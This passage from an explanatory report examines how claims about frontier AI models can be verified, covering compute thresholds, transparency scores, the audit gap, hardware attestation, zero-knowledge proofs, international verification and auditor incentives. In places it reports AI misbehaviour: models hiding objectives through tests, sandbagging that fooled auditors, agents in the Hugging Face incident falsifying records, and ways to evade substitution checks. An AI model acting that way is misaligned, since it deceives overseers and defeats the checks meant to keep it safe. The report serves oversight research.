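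A threshold is still practical because a company can tell before training whether it will cross it, while nobody can measure what a model can do until it exists. The AI Act also lets a provider argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate one below it as posing such risk because of its test results, number of users or other features. Parameter counts have a smaller role in the Act. A recital quoted by the European Commission treats a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general enough to perform a wide range of tasks. That measure puts the smallest Gemma 3 model in the depth calculations in the same category as Astra.

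OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed instead using pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. As Kaplan describes it, each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in design and data that a count of operations misses, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3. Their losses were about the same, but their overall capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

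An architecture description has the same weakness and would miss even more. A regulator who estimated danger from the number of layers, parameters or both would have rated Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B about the same, although their test scores differ widely.

### What companies publish

Since the EU's documents are private, the public depends on what companies choose to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

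Four of the indicators concern the model itself. A company earns one point for disclosing the model's basic properties (its inputs, outputs, size, components and architecture), one for describing the architecture in detail, one for naming any models from which it derives, and one for stating how much time and computation the model needs to do a specified task. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned none of these four points.

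The six companies that scored zero didn't publish detailed descriptions of their models' architectures, so nobody outside could calculate an opaque serial depth for those models, as Google DeepMind's researchers did for Gemma 3. A company could still score zero if some facts about its model were public. It was public knowledge that OpenAI's model accepted text and images, but OpenAI got no credit for that because it hadn't disclosed the other basic properties.

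Google's zero is for Gemini 2.5, its flagship at the time. The company describes Gemma's layers in detail, so its secrecy seems to depend on a model's commercial importance. Outsiders therefore know least about the models that matter most for safety. The Index also covers data, computing power and use, so releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee a high score. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can read the architecture of their models from the published files.

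The average fell from 58 in 2024, but Wan and colleagues had changed the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't reliably measure growing secrecy. AI21 Labs is a clearer example, because in 2024 it disclosed that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ operations, but in 2025 it gave no figure, even though it was one of the three most open companies in the Index. Signatories of the EU's code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics like usage policies.

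These scores are also getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all of which the companies have since replaced. But OpenAI's system card for Astra leaves out the number of layers and loops, which suggests that little has changed.

### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu tried to determine whether a regulator that gets everything the law provides for could check the claims the law is concerned with. They studied 21 laws, codes and guidelines from around the world. For each one, they compared the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes (A) with the level that independent verifiers can get in practice (V). If A is higher than V, they call the difference an "audit gap".

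V is the highest level of access that four evaluators (METR, AISI, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. Each document was then given a colour.

| Rating | Meaning | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Partly green, partly amber | Verifiers can already check some of the claims | 1 |
| Amber | Special access arrangements could close the gap | 16 |
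| Red | Closing the gap would take access that verifiers don't have at scale | 3 |
| No rating | | 1 |

The partly green one is Singapore's AI Verify, a set of tests and a questionnaire on matters such as bias and robustness. The red ones are California's SB 53 and the stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, along with the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Those rules require that a human overseer be able to interpret the system's output correctly, but don't specify how to confirm that an interpretation is correct. The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk are amber.

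Seth and Sankarapu conclude that every document contains at least one claim that verifiers cannot check with the access they have. They tested this by changing the five most debatable amber ratings to green for narrow claims. The conclusion held because verifiers still could not check claims about hidden objectives and deception.

The general conclusion is plausible and agrees with the auditing experiments, but the individual ratings are much less reliable. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary texts and relied on secondary sources and official summaries for the rest. One of the four was SB 53. Even so, they list civil penalties among the provisions that California dropped, although the act contains them. They also refer to four red rows where their table has three, apparently because they counted the vetoed bill twice.

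A more serious problem is that the colours depend on a judgement about what each law requires. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk have the same entry for access, behavioural tests plus documentation, but SB 53 is red and the AI Act's rules are amber. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu read it as requiring developers to establish that their models have no hidden objectives. But SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary of the results, so a developer could comply by reporting that it had looked for hidden objectives and couldn't rule them out. On that reading, complying doesn't depend on any access that verifiers lack, but it doesn't show that the model is safe either.

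Their measure of V may also be out of date. In 2026 METR saw raw chains of thought from four companies' internal models, and the Commission gained powers that no voluntary evaluator has. If the AI Office used Article 92 to get access to a model's internals, the gap for the EU would shrink, at least in theory. But better access would not close the gap for the claims that are hardest to verify, because auditors with full access to the weights still misjudged most of the models in the sandbagging experiments.

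Defenders of the current approach argue that good tests and a well-documented safety argument can limit risk to an acceptable level, as they do for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree when the claim has clear bounds, such as a maximum difference in error rates between two groups or a specified level of robustness. But they object that aircraft and medical devices fail in fairly well-understood ways and operate in conditions limited by physics or chemistry, while frontier AI does not yet have comparable limits. They would change their minds if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release by testing behaviour alone.

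They also concede that the gap may be partly deliberate. Regulators in many fields check that a company has followed a sound process because they can't verify the outcome directly. This is a reasonable way to regulate, and SB 53 makes most sense as a law of that kind. But readers may mistake proof that the company followed its process for proof that the model is safe. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to state which claims documents and tests can support, and to set a different standard of evidence for claims that a model lacks some hidden property. Under such a law, a developer could use its Annex XI documentation to show that a model has no input for sound, but not to show that it has no hidden objective.

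## Technical prototypes: checking that a description matches the running system

Regulators who receive a developer's documentation still have to check whether it is accurate and describes the system in use. Aviation regulators have far more practice at this than AI regulators, but they failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

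### The Boeing 737 MAX

Both crashes involved MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail. In Boeing's original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing changed the design in March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. The new version also worked at low speed and could move the stabilizer 2.5 degrees at a time. Since the stabilizer could move only 4.2 degrees in that direction, two uncorrected activations could take it to its limit.

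Boeing did not update the stabilizer's safety assessment to match the redesign, even when it submitted a revision of the assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eight months later. The FAA accepted the revision a month after that and left final approval to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

Some people at the FAA did know about the change. Boeing told the committee that it had mentioned the new design to the agency many times and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. Boeing had also sent the FAA an updated version of a different document. But key certification engineers and the officials who approved the level of pilot training told the government's inspector general they hadn't known, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020).

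The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), an international panel of aviation regulators, found that information about MCAS had reached disconnected groups in fragments. The panel believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have required a formal paper on this new use of the stabilizer, and that the paper would probably have revealed the danger. The certification produced 88 such papers, none of them specifically about MCAS.

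The safety assessment described an earlier version of the software, so it could mislead readers without anyone lying. The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

If the assessment had included a digital fingerprint of the software it covered, an automatic check could have caught the mismatch with the redesigned software. But the check would not have shown that the change was dangerous. It would also have missed another flaw, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, because that design met the certification requirements.

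### How attestation works

The usual digital fingerprint is a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing one weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or make another file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model, and others can later check whether a model is the same one by comparing hashes.

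Attestation links a published hash to the model a server is running, which the hash can't do by itself. It uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a part of a computer with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner can't read. When the enclave starts, secure hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs the measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. Anyone can check the signature with the hardware maker's public key.

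*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this mechanism in an audit designed for parties that do not trust one another or the company that runs the server.

| Party | What it keeps secret | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights | Competitors could copy the model |
| Auditor | The test questions and code, shared only with the regulator | The developer could train the model to pass |
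| User | The prompts | They may be private |
| Hardware maker | The signing key | Anyone who had it could forge attestations |

### One audit, step by step

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on a test. An enclave starts from a published software image and generates a public key and a private key. The hardware signs a statement containing the image's measurements and the public key.
2. The developer checks the signature, compares the measurements with the published image, and encrypts the model with a key that only the enclave can recover. The auditor does the same with the test.
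3. The enclave decrypts both and calculates their hashes. It runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the measurements.
4. The enclave releases only an overall score. A signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model and the test goes into a public log, and the enclave shuts down.
5. To serve users, the developer loads the model into a fresh enclave, which has read the log. This enclave hashes the model and shuts down if the hash is not the audited one.
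6. A user checks the new enclave's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement that links the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit score.

If the answer is harmful, the user can take the signed statement to a regulator, and the developer can't plausibly blame a different model.

In the published pseudocode for step 4, the signature covers the two hashes but not the score. This is probably a slip, since the accompanying text describes a signature over all three, but a system built exactly as the pseudocode is written would let someone attach a false score to a genuine audit. The hashes would also have to cover the deployment configuration.

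Attestation could make an architecture description much more credible. If the code that defines the architecture is public, the developer can include it in the published image, and anyone can confirm that the enclave runs it. For a secret design such as Astra's, an enclave could sign the result of a depth-counting program together with a hash of the code. An evaluator could then check that the code belongs to the model in use. The signature would also have to cover the number of loops.

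### What the prototype ran, and what it cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 in an Amazon enclave. They compressed the model by storing each weight in 4 bits, then gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language. For comparison, they ran the compressed model on ordinary processors and the uncompressed model on a graphics chip (GPU), the usual hardware for AI.

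| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | General-knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The paper's headline figure, that the audit costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, is for four ordinary cores without an enclave. At the prices in the table, running the audit in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as using the GPU. The enclave accounts for a factor of 2.2 and the slow processor for the rest. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on GPUs with built-in enclaves to have an overhead as low as fivefold.

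At the prototype's speed, an agent would take more than six days to write a million tokens, and many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained more tokens than that. Memory is also an obstacle. Nvidia's H100 GPU has enclave features, but when Schnabl and colleagues wrote, an enclave could not span several GPUs. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight H100s can hold.

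The design gets around the memory limit by letting a developer audit a compressed copy and offer users the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from the full model. That statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. The full model scored 7.5 points higher than the copy on general knowledge, although part of that difference came from a setting for how much text the model could see.

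Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker. In the prototype, that is Amazon, which also runs the servers. Researchers have broken enclaves before, for example by giving the processor false information about where data sits in memory. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. But then a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test.

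### A genuine score from a weak test

Attestation can prove which model was tested and what it scored, but not that the test measures safety. In the prototype's toxicity test, a small classifier flagged 2.4% of the answers. A signature on that figure would show that the classifier flagged that share, but not that it classified the answers correctly. The score is also weak evidence of resistance to attack, because only about 1.8% of the benchmark's prompts, or about nine in a sample of 500, are attempts to get past a model's safeguards.

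Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test result. Attestation addresses the first weakness but not the second. A model that hides an objective throughout the test gets the same signed score as one with no hidden objective. Keeping the questions secret makes cheating harder, but users then can't read the test behind the score and have to rely on the auditor's competence and independence.

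However, an enclave could run better tests. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers trained on a model's activations caught 95% to 99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. An auditor could run such classifiers inside an enclave without seeing the weights, which would remove much of the developer's reason to refuse access. The enclave wouldn't make the classifiers better at recognising unfamiliar kinds of lie, their main weakness in Goyal and colleagues' experiments.

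### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers

A zero-knowledge proof can link an answer to a model without trusted hardware. It is a piece of data that lets anyone check that a developer did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers in it.

The small network f(x) = w₂ · max(0, w₁x + b) shows how this works. The developer first publishes a hash of w₁, b and w₂, mixed with random data so that nobody can find them by guessing. A user then sends an input x and receives an output y. The developer has to prove that it knows numbers that match the hash and satisfy three conditions:

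- h = w₁x + b
- r(r − h) = 0, with r ≥ 0 and r ≥ h
- y = w₂r

The second condition expresses the ReLU. The product is zero only if r equals 0 or h, and the inequalities make r the larger of the two. Suppose the developer has committed to w₁ = 3, b = 0 and w₂ = 1. An input of 0.5 gives h = 1.5, r = 1.5 and y = 1.5. If the developer secretly used w₁ = 1, the output would be 0.5, and no numbers that match the hash would satisfy the conditions for that output.

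The conditions are public and completely describe the architecture, while the weights and intermediate values stay secret. Without an architecture description, the developer would have nothing to prove the answer against.

Proof systems use random checks so that the user doesn't have to repeat the whole calculation. A simple version works for multiplying grids of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two n × n grids, A and B, gives C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes n³ steps. The user can instead choose a random list of n numbers, v, and check whether A(Bv) equals Cv, which takes 3n² steps. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For n = 5,376, the width of Gemma 3 27B, the check takes about 1,800 times fewer steps. Zero-knowledge systems apply related checks to disguised versions of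 the numbers.

Producing the proof is much harder than checking it, because the proof has to cover every step of the model's computation. Gemma 3 27B performs about 26 billion multiplications for each token, or 13 trillion for a 500-token answer, not counting attention. Proof systems also usually work with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's weights first and commit to the rounded version.

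Schnabl and colleagues describe a zero-knowledge system from 2024 as orders of magnitude slower than secure hardware. If it were a hundred times slower than their enclave, a model with 8 billion weights would need almost a minute per token. Proving every answer from a frontier model would be far too slow at that rate.

A developer could prove a random sample of answers instead. It would publish a hash of every answer before the auditor chose which ones it had to prove. If 1% of the answers came from a different model, 300 checks would catch at least one of them about 95% of the time.

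### Proofs about training data

Proving which weights produced an answer doesn't show how the developer trained them. To show that, the developer could commit to the training data, the code and the random choices made in training, and save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. A verifier can then repeat the training from some of the saved copies to the next and compare the results. The last copy must match the model in use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes this kind of partial re-run among its methods.

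A zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-run and keep the data secret, but a proof of the entire run looks impractical because training takes so much computation. Training Gemma 3 27B took roughly 90 billion times as many operations as generating a 500-token answer.

Spot checks take much less computation, but they work best against large deceptions. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 stretches, and a verifier repeats 50 of them at random. The verifier has a more than 99% chance of catching the deception if the developer lied about 100 stretches, but only a 5% chance if the developer lied about one. The 6,000 coding examples that made GPT-4o praise Nazis could easily fit into one stretch of a large run.

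Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples takes little computation, so a verifier could repeat all of it. Alternatively, the developer could fine-tune the model inside an enclave, which would sign a statement linking the original model, the data and the result. Schnabl and colleagues say their design could support this.

Repeating training exactly is also difficult. Chips can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding, and the small differences build up. The verifier therefore has to accept results that are close but not identical, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. A successful check shows only that the developer used the data it committed to. Someone would still have to look through that data for anything like the poisonous fish recipes.

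### Testing for a substituted model

Without an enclave or a proof, outsiders can look for signs that a provider has switched models, for example to a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. The simplest test is to send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then check whether the answers differ more than chance would explain. Anyone can do this for an open-weight model, but for a closed one the auditor would need answers saved from the original audit.

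Schnabl and colleagues' results suggest that benchmark scores are a poor way to check that the running model matches its description. Of 500 answers in the toxicity test, the classifier flagged 12 from the compressed model in the enclave and 13 from the uncompressed one, too small a difference to tell them apart. The 7.5-point difference in general knowledge is more helpful, but the compressed model's own score varied by four points between set-ups because its output is partly random. With 500 questions, a 7.5-point difference would be enough to suspect a mismatch, but not enough to allege one.

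An auditor with grey-box access could compare the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next word. This test should be more sensitive, because compression slightly changes many of those probabilities even when the answer stays the same.

A provider could defeat any of these tests by recognising the auditor's prompts and sending them to the original model, or by switching models after the test ends. The tests can therefore expose a substitution but can't rule one out. Attestation is stronger because it covers every answer a user receives.

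### Verification between states that distrust one another

A company and its auditor can usually rely on the same courts and buy the same chips, but rival states may suspect each other's chips, software and inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine whether such states could still check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, including that developers can spread training across many small data centres and the rules must cover secret military and intelligence work.

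Their main proposal involves a neutral data centre that the states build and guard together. Suppose two states agree not to use models that fail certain tests. Equipment in each state's own data centres records cryptographic commitments to the code, weights and data in use. These commitments work like the hashes above. The state under inspection then sends encrypted copies of the code, weights and data to the neutral data centre. Computers there check that the copies match the commitments and run the other state's secret tests, and only the results leave the centre.

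The commitments could come from enclave features that some leading AI chips already have. Alternatively, new devices in the network equipment could record commitments to all the data that passes through. States could use both methods, so that a flaw in one would not ruin the scheme.

The network devices would reduce the need to trust chipmakers. Nobody can inspect an entire advanced chip without destroying it, but states could build the devices from older, simpler chips that they manufacture together. Harack and colleagues estimate that such devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. They estimate that new features on AI chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's computing power. "Several months" seems optimistic, since they also say the difficulty, cost and time of using the network method at scale are largely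 unknown.

| Type of agreement | Can states verify it today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Rules for computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Rules for AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited extent | To a limited extent |

These estimates, from July 2025, depend on states being willing to pay for the work and accept inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into six layers, which use features on the chips, separate hardware and people. Its methods include whistleblower programmes and sensors that help account for a data centre's computing power. Combining methods makes sense because each has weaknesses. Harack and colleagues note that states could set up personnel-based schemes fairly quickly, but consider them too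 unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

The state under inspection also can't easily tell whether secret tests measure what the agreement covers or are meant to extract the state's secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest developing ways to test the tests, but accept that these may never be perfect. They also list deliberate underperformance by models as an open challenge, and a neutral data centre would not solve it. States would probably find it easier to verify a limit on computing power than a promise that models have no hidden objectives.

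## Audit institutions: who chooses, pays and protects the auditor

Attestation can prove which model an auditor tested, but most people will never see or repeat the test, so they have to decide whether to believe the auditor. An auditor whose income or access depends on the company under audit has a reason to judge it leniently. Economists have measured the effect of this incentive in a field where someone can check the auditors' answers.

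### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee. To prevent cheating, the state requires auditors to renew their certification every two years, bars them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and can revoke their certification for false reports.

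*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these rules did not produce honest audits. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit that typically cost much more to do properly, so some auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

The researchers and the state regulator tried a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random and changed four things:

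- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

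The other factories kept the old system. Engineers repeated some of the readings there too, without telling the auditors in advance.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely put a factory's pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest auditors.

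The factories also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat visits do little if auditors can still win customers by being known as lenient, and random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Higher pay alone is unlikely to have been enough, since an auditor could have taken the larger fee and kept inventing readings.

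### How far the comparison with AI goes

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other industries, and AI auditing differs in several ways from the pollution audits they studied. For example, an engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney again, but no such measurement can check the claim that "the risk from misalignment is low". A second auditor could still repeat narrower work, such as the sampling check on OpenAI's transcripts.

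Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms that could do the same job. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and perhaps a dozen well-known evaluation groups, many with their own specialities. If only two groups can judge a particular risk, assigning one at random does little to reduce the developer's influence.

Auditors' incentives also differ. METR took no payment for investigating the Hugging Face incident, but it could still lose future access. A legal right of access would remove that risk, though paying auditors from a central pool would not.

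The failure of the old system is easier to apply to AI. Gujarat already had certification, a limit on repeat engagements and a penalty for false reports when 29% of audits were wrong. Several proposals for AI audits rely on similar safeguards and still let the company choose its auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

Even a fully independent auditor can conclude only what the evidence supports. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to help readers tell a light review from a deep one.

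At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, the auditor would take even less on trust, and at AAL-4 the auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

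Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent its staff use. An auditor at the lowest level could report that the company's documents support the claim. With more access, the auditor could check the claim against logs and interviews. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would need to be able to find unmonitored agents that the company was hiding. Even that might not be enough, because in the Hugging Face incident the agents falsified records that OpenAI itself relied on.

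Audit findings go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, conduct another review after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks to track what changes fastest. A finding would lapse once its stated assumptions no longer held.

Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). They know the practical obstacles well, but they are also recommending more work for their own profession.

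### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Its four layers are technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the accord as voluntary but "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves.

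The accord had no dates until the White House published deadlines in December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January, each should have minimum standards for its controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing any work, so a company could meet the hiring deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

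Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could still claim to have kept its promise if its auditor had helped design the controls it was judging, or had agreed to leave the most serious risks out of the audit. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and recommends accreditation and minimum qualifications, which would favour established firms like Schellman. But the criticism is right, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord.

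Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more worried about what happens after an audit. Bogen told Rubio-Licht (*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026) that outside testers can find faults but can't make a company fix them. Bogen wants measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix faults, and a clear division of responsibilities. Without these, audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and Bogen notes that third-party assessments have repeatedly proved limited in finance and aviation. Under the accord, a company's own team responds to the auditor's findings, and its own board committee oversees the response.

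### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make audits compulsory. Members of both parties introduced the bill in July. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to committees. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill and that this is the first time the company has backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

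Under the bill, large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own published safety framework. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a government-licensed "independent verification organisation". It would judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, including for models used only inside the company, and report at least every six months.

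The access provisions are strong. Both kinds of auditor would have access to the staff, systems and unredacted records they reasonably needed, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't ask for changes before the government saw it. If the verifier found an imminent danger of catastrophe, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

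But the developer would choose the auditor in both cases. The bill forbids the annual auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the result. These rules exclude the crudest corruption, but a developer could still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. The Gujarat experiment removed the incentive this gives auditors to be lenient.

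The verifier's test makes this problem worse. A developer passes if its safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would speed up medical research but has a small chance of causing a disaster. Two honest experts could easily disagree about whether that is acceptable, and a developer could choose the one who valued medical research more. That expert could approve the model without lying, whereas auditors in Gujarat had to misreport a number to please a factory.

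The bill has partial remedies. The government would license only verifiers that were independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved proved to lack acceptable safeguards. The government could also order a further assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. This resembles Gujarat's repeat visits, but the government would choose when to do it instead of selecting cases at random. Verifiers would otherwise face few consequences for a faulty report, because the bill protects them from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

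The bill's coverage may also shrink over time. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the government could raise that threshold but not lower it, even as developers learn to train capable models with less computation.

### Illinois and an industry standards body

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Those audits may never begin, because the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing similar duties of their own. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 315 among the laws this provision targets.

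Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis based his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Such a body could assign testers so that no company picked its own. But if the three companies also funded and governed it, they would still control who tests their models, though jointly rather than individually.

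Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" based on a financial regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created the board in 2002, and it can inspect audit firms and punish bad work. An AI version would provide something like Gujarat's repeat visits, but it would not assign auditors at random or pay them from a central fund. American companies still choose and pay their financial auditors, and in 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no country that had fundamentally reformed auditors' incentives.

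| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What access is guaranteed? | Who publishes? | What follows a bad finding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool | Three visits a year | Nobody; the regulator gets the report | Possible fine or closure |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | None in the published deadlines | Not stated in the published deadlines | The company's own team responds |
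| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | The developer | Necessary records, staff and systems | The developer, with redactions | Fines for breaking its own framework |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | The developer, from licensed organisations | The developer | The same, on a continuing basis | The developer, with redactions; the government gets the report directly | Recommended fixes, and possible suspension if danger is imminent |

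None of the American arrangements takes the choice of auditor away from the developer, but Congress could change that by building on the FRONTIER Act, which already has the government collect fees from large developers to pay for a register. The government could collect audit fees in the same way, but someone would then have to assign the auditors. A government could abuse that power to get a good result for a favoured company, which may be a reason to assign auditors by lot or through an independent body.

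### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that evaluators at Anthropic would have about as much access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised a similar arrangement.

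Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why an evaluator would want to be embedded in an AI company. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Such a test could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved an unreleased prototype. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every agent. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator. However, the investigation at OpenAI supports the argument, since the investigators got nearly complete data only after repeated visits.

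Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need to talk to people. Chiodo told Krywko that giving auditors a million documents is as useless as giving them none. But Chiodo thinks auditors who have a desk at the company and go to staff drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

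They also object to Anthropic's right to redact. Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding only because it was unfavourable. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Redaction is a problem even if the company acts in good faith. In METR's November review of Anthropic, readers could not see most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

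#### The September letter

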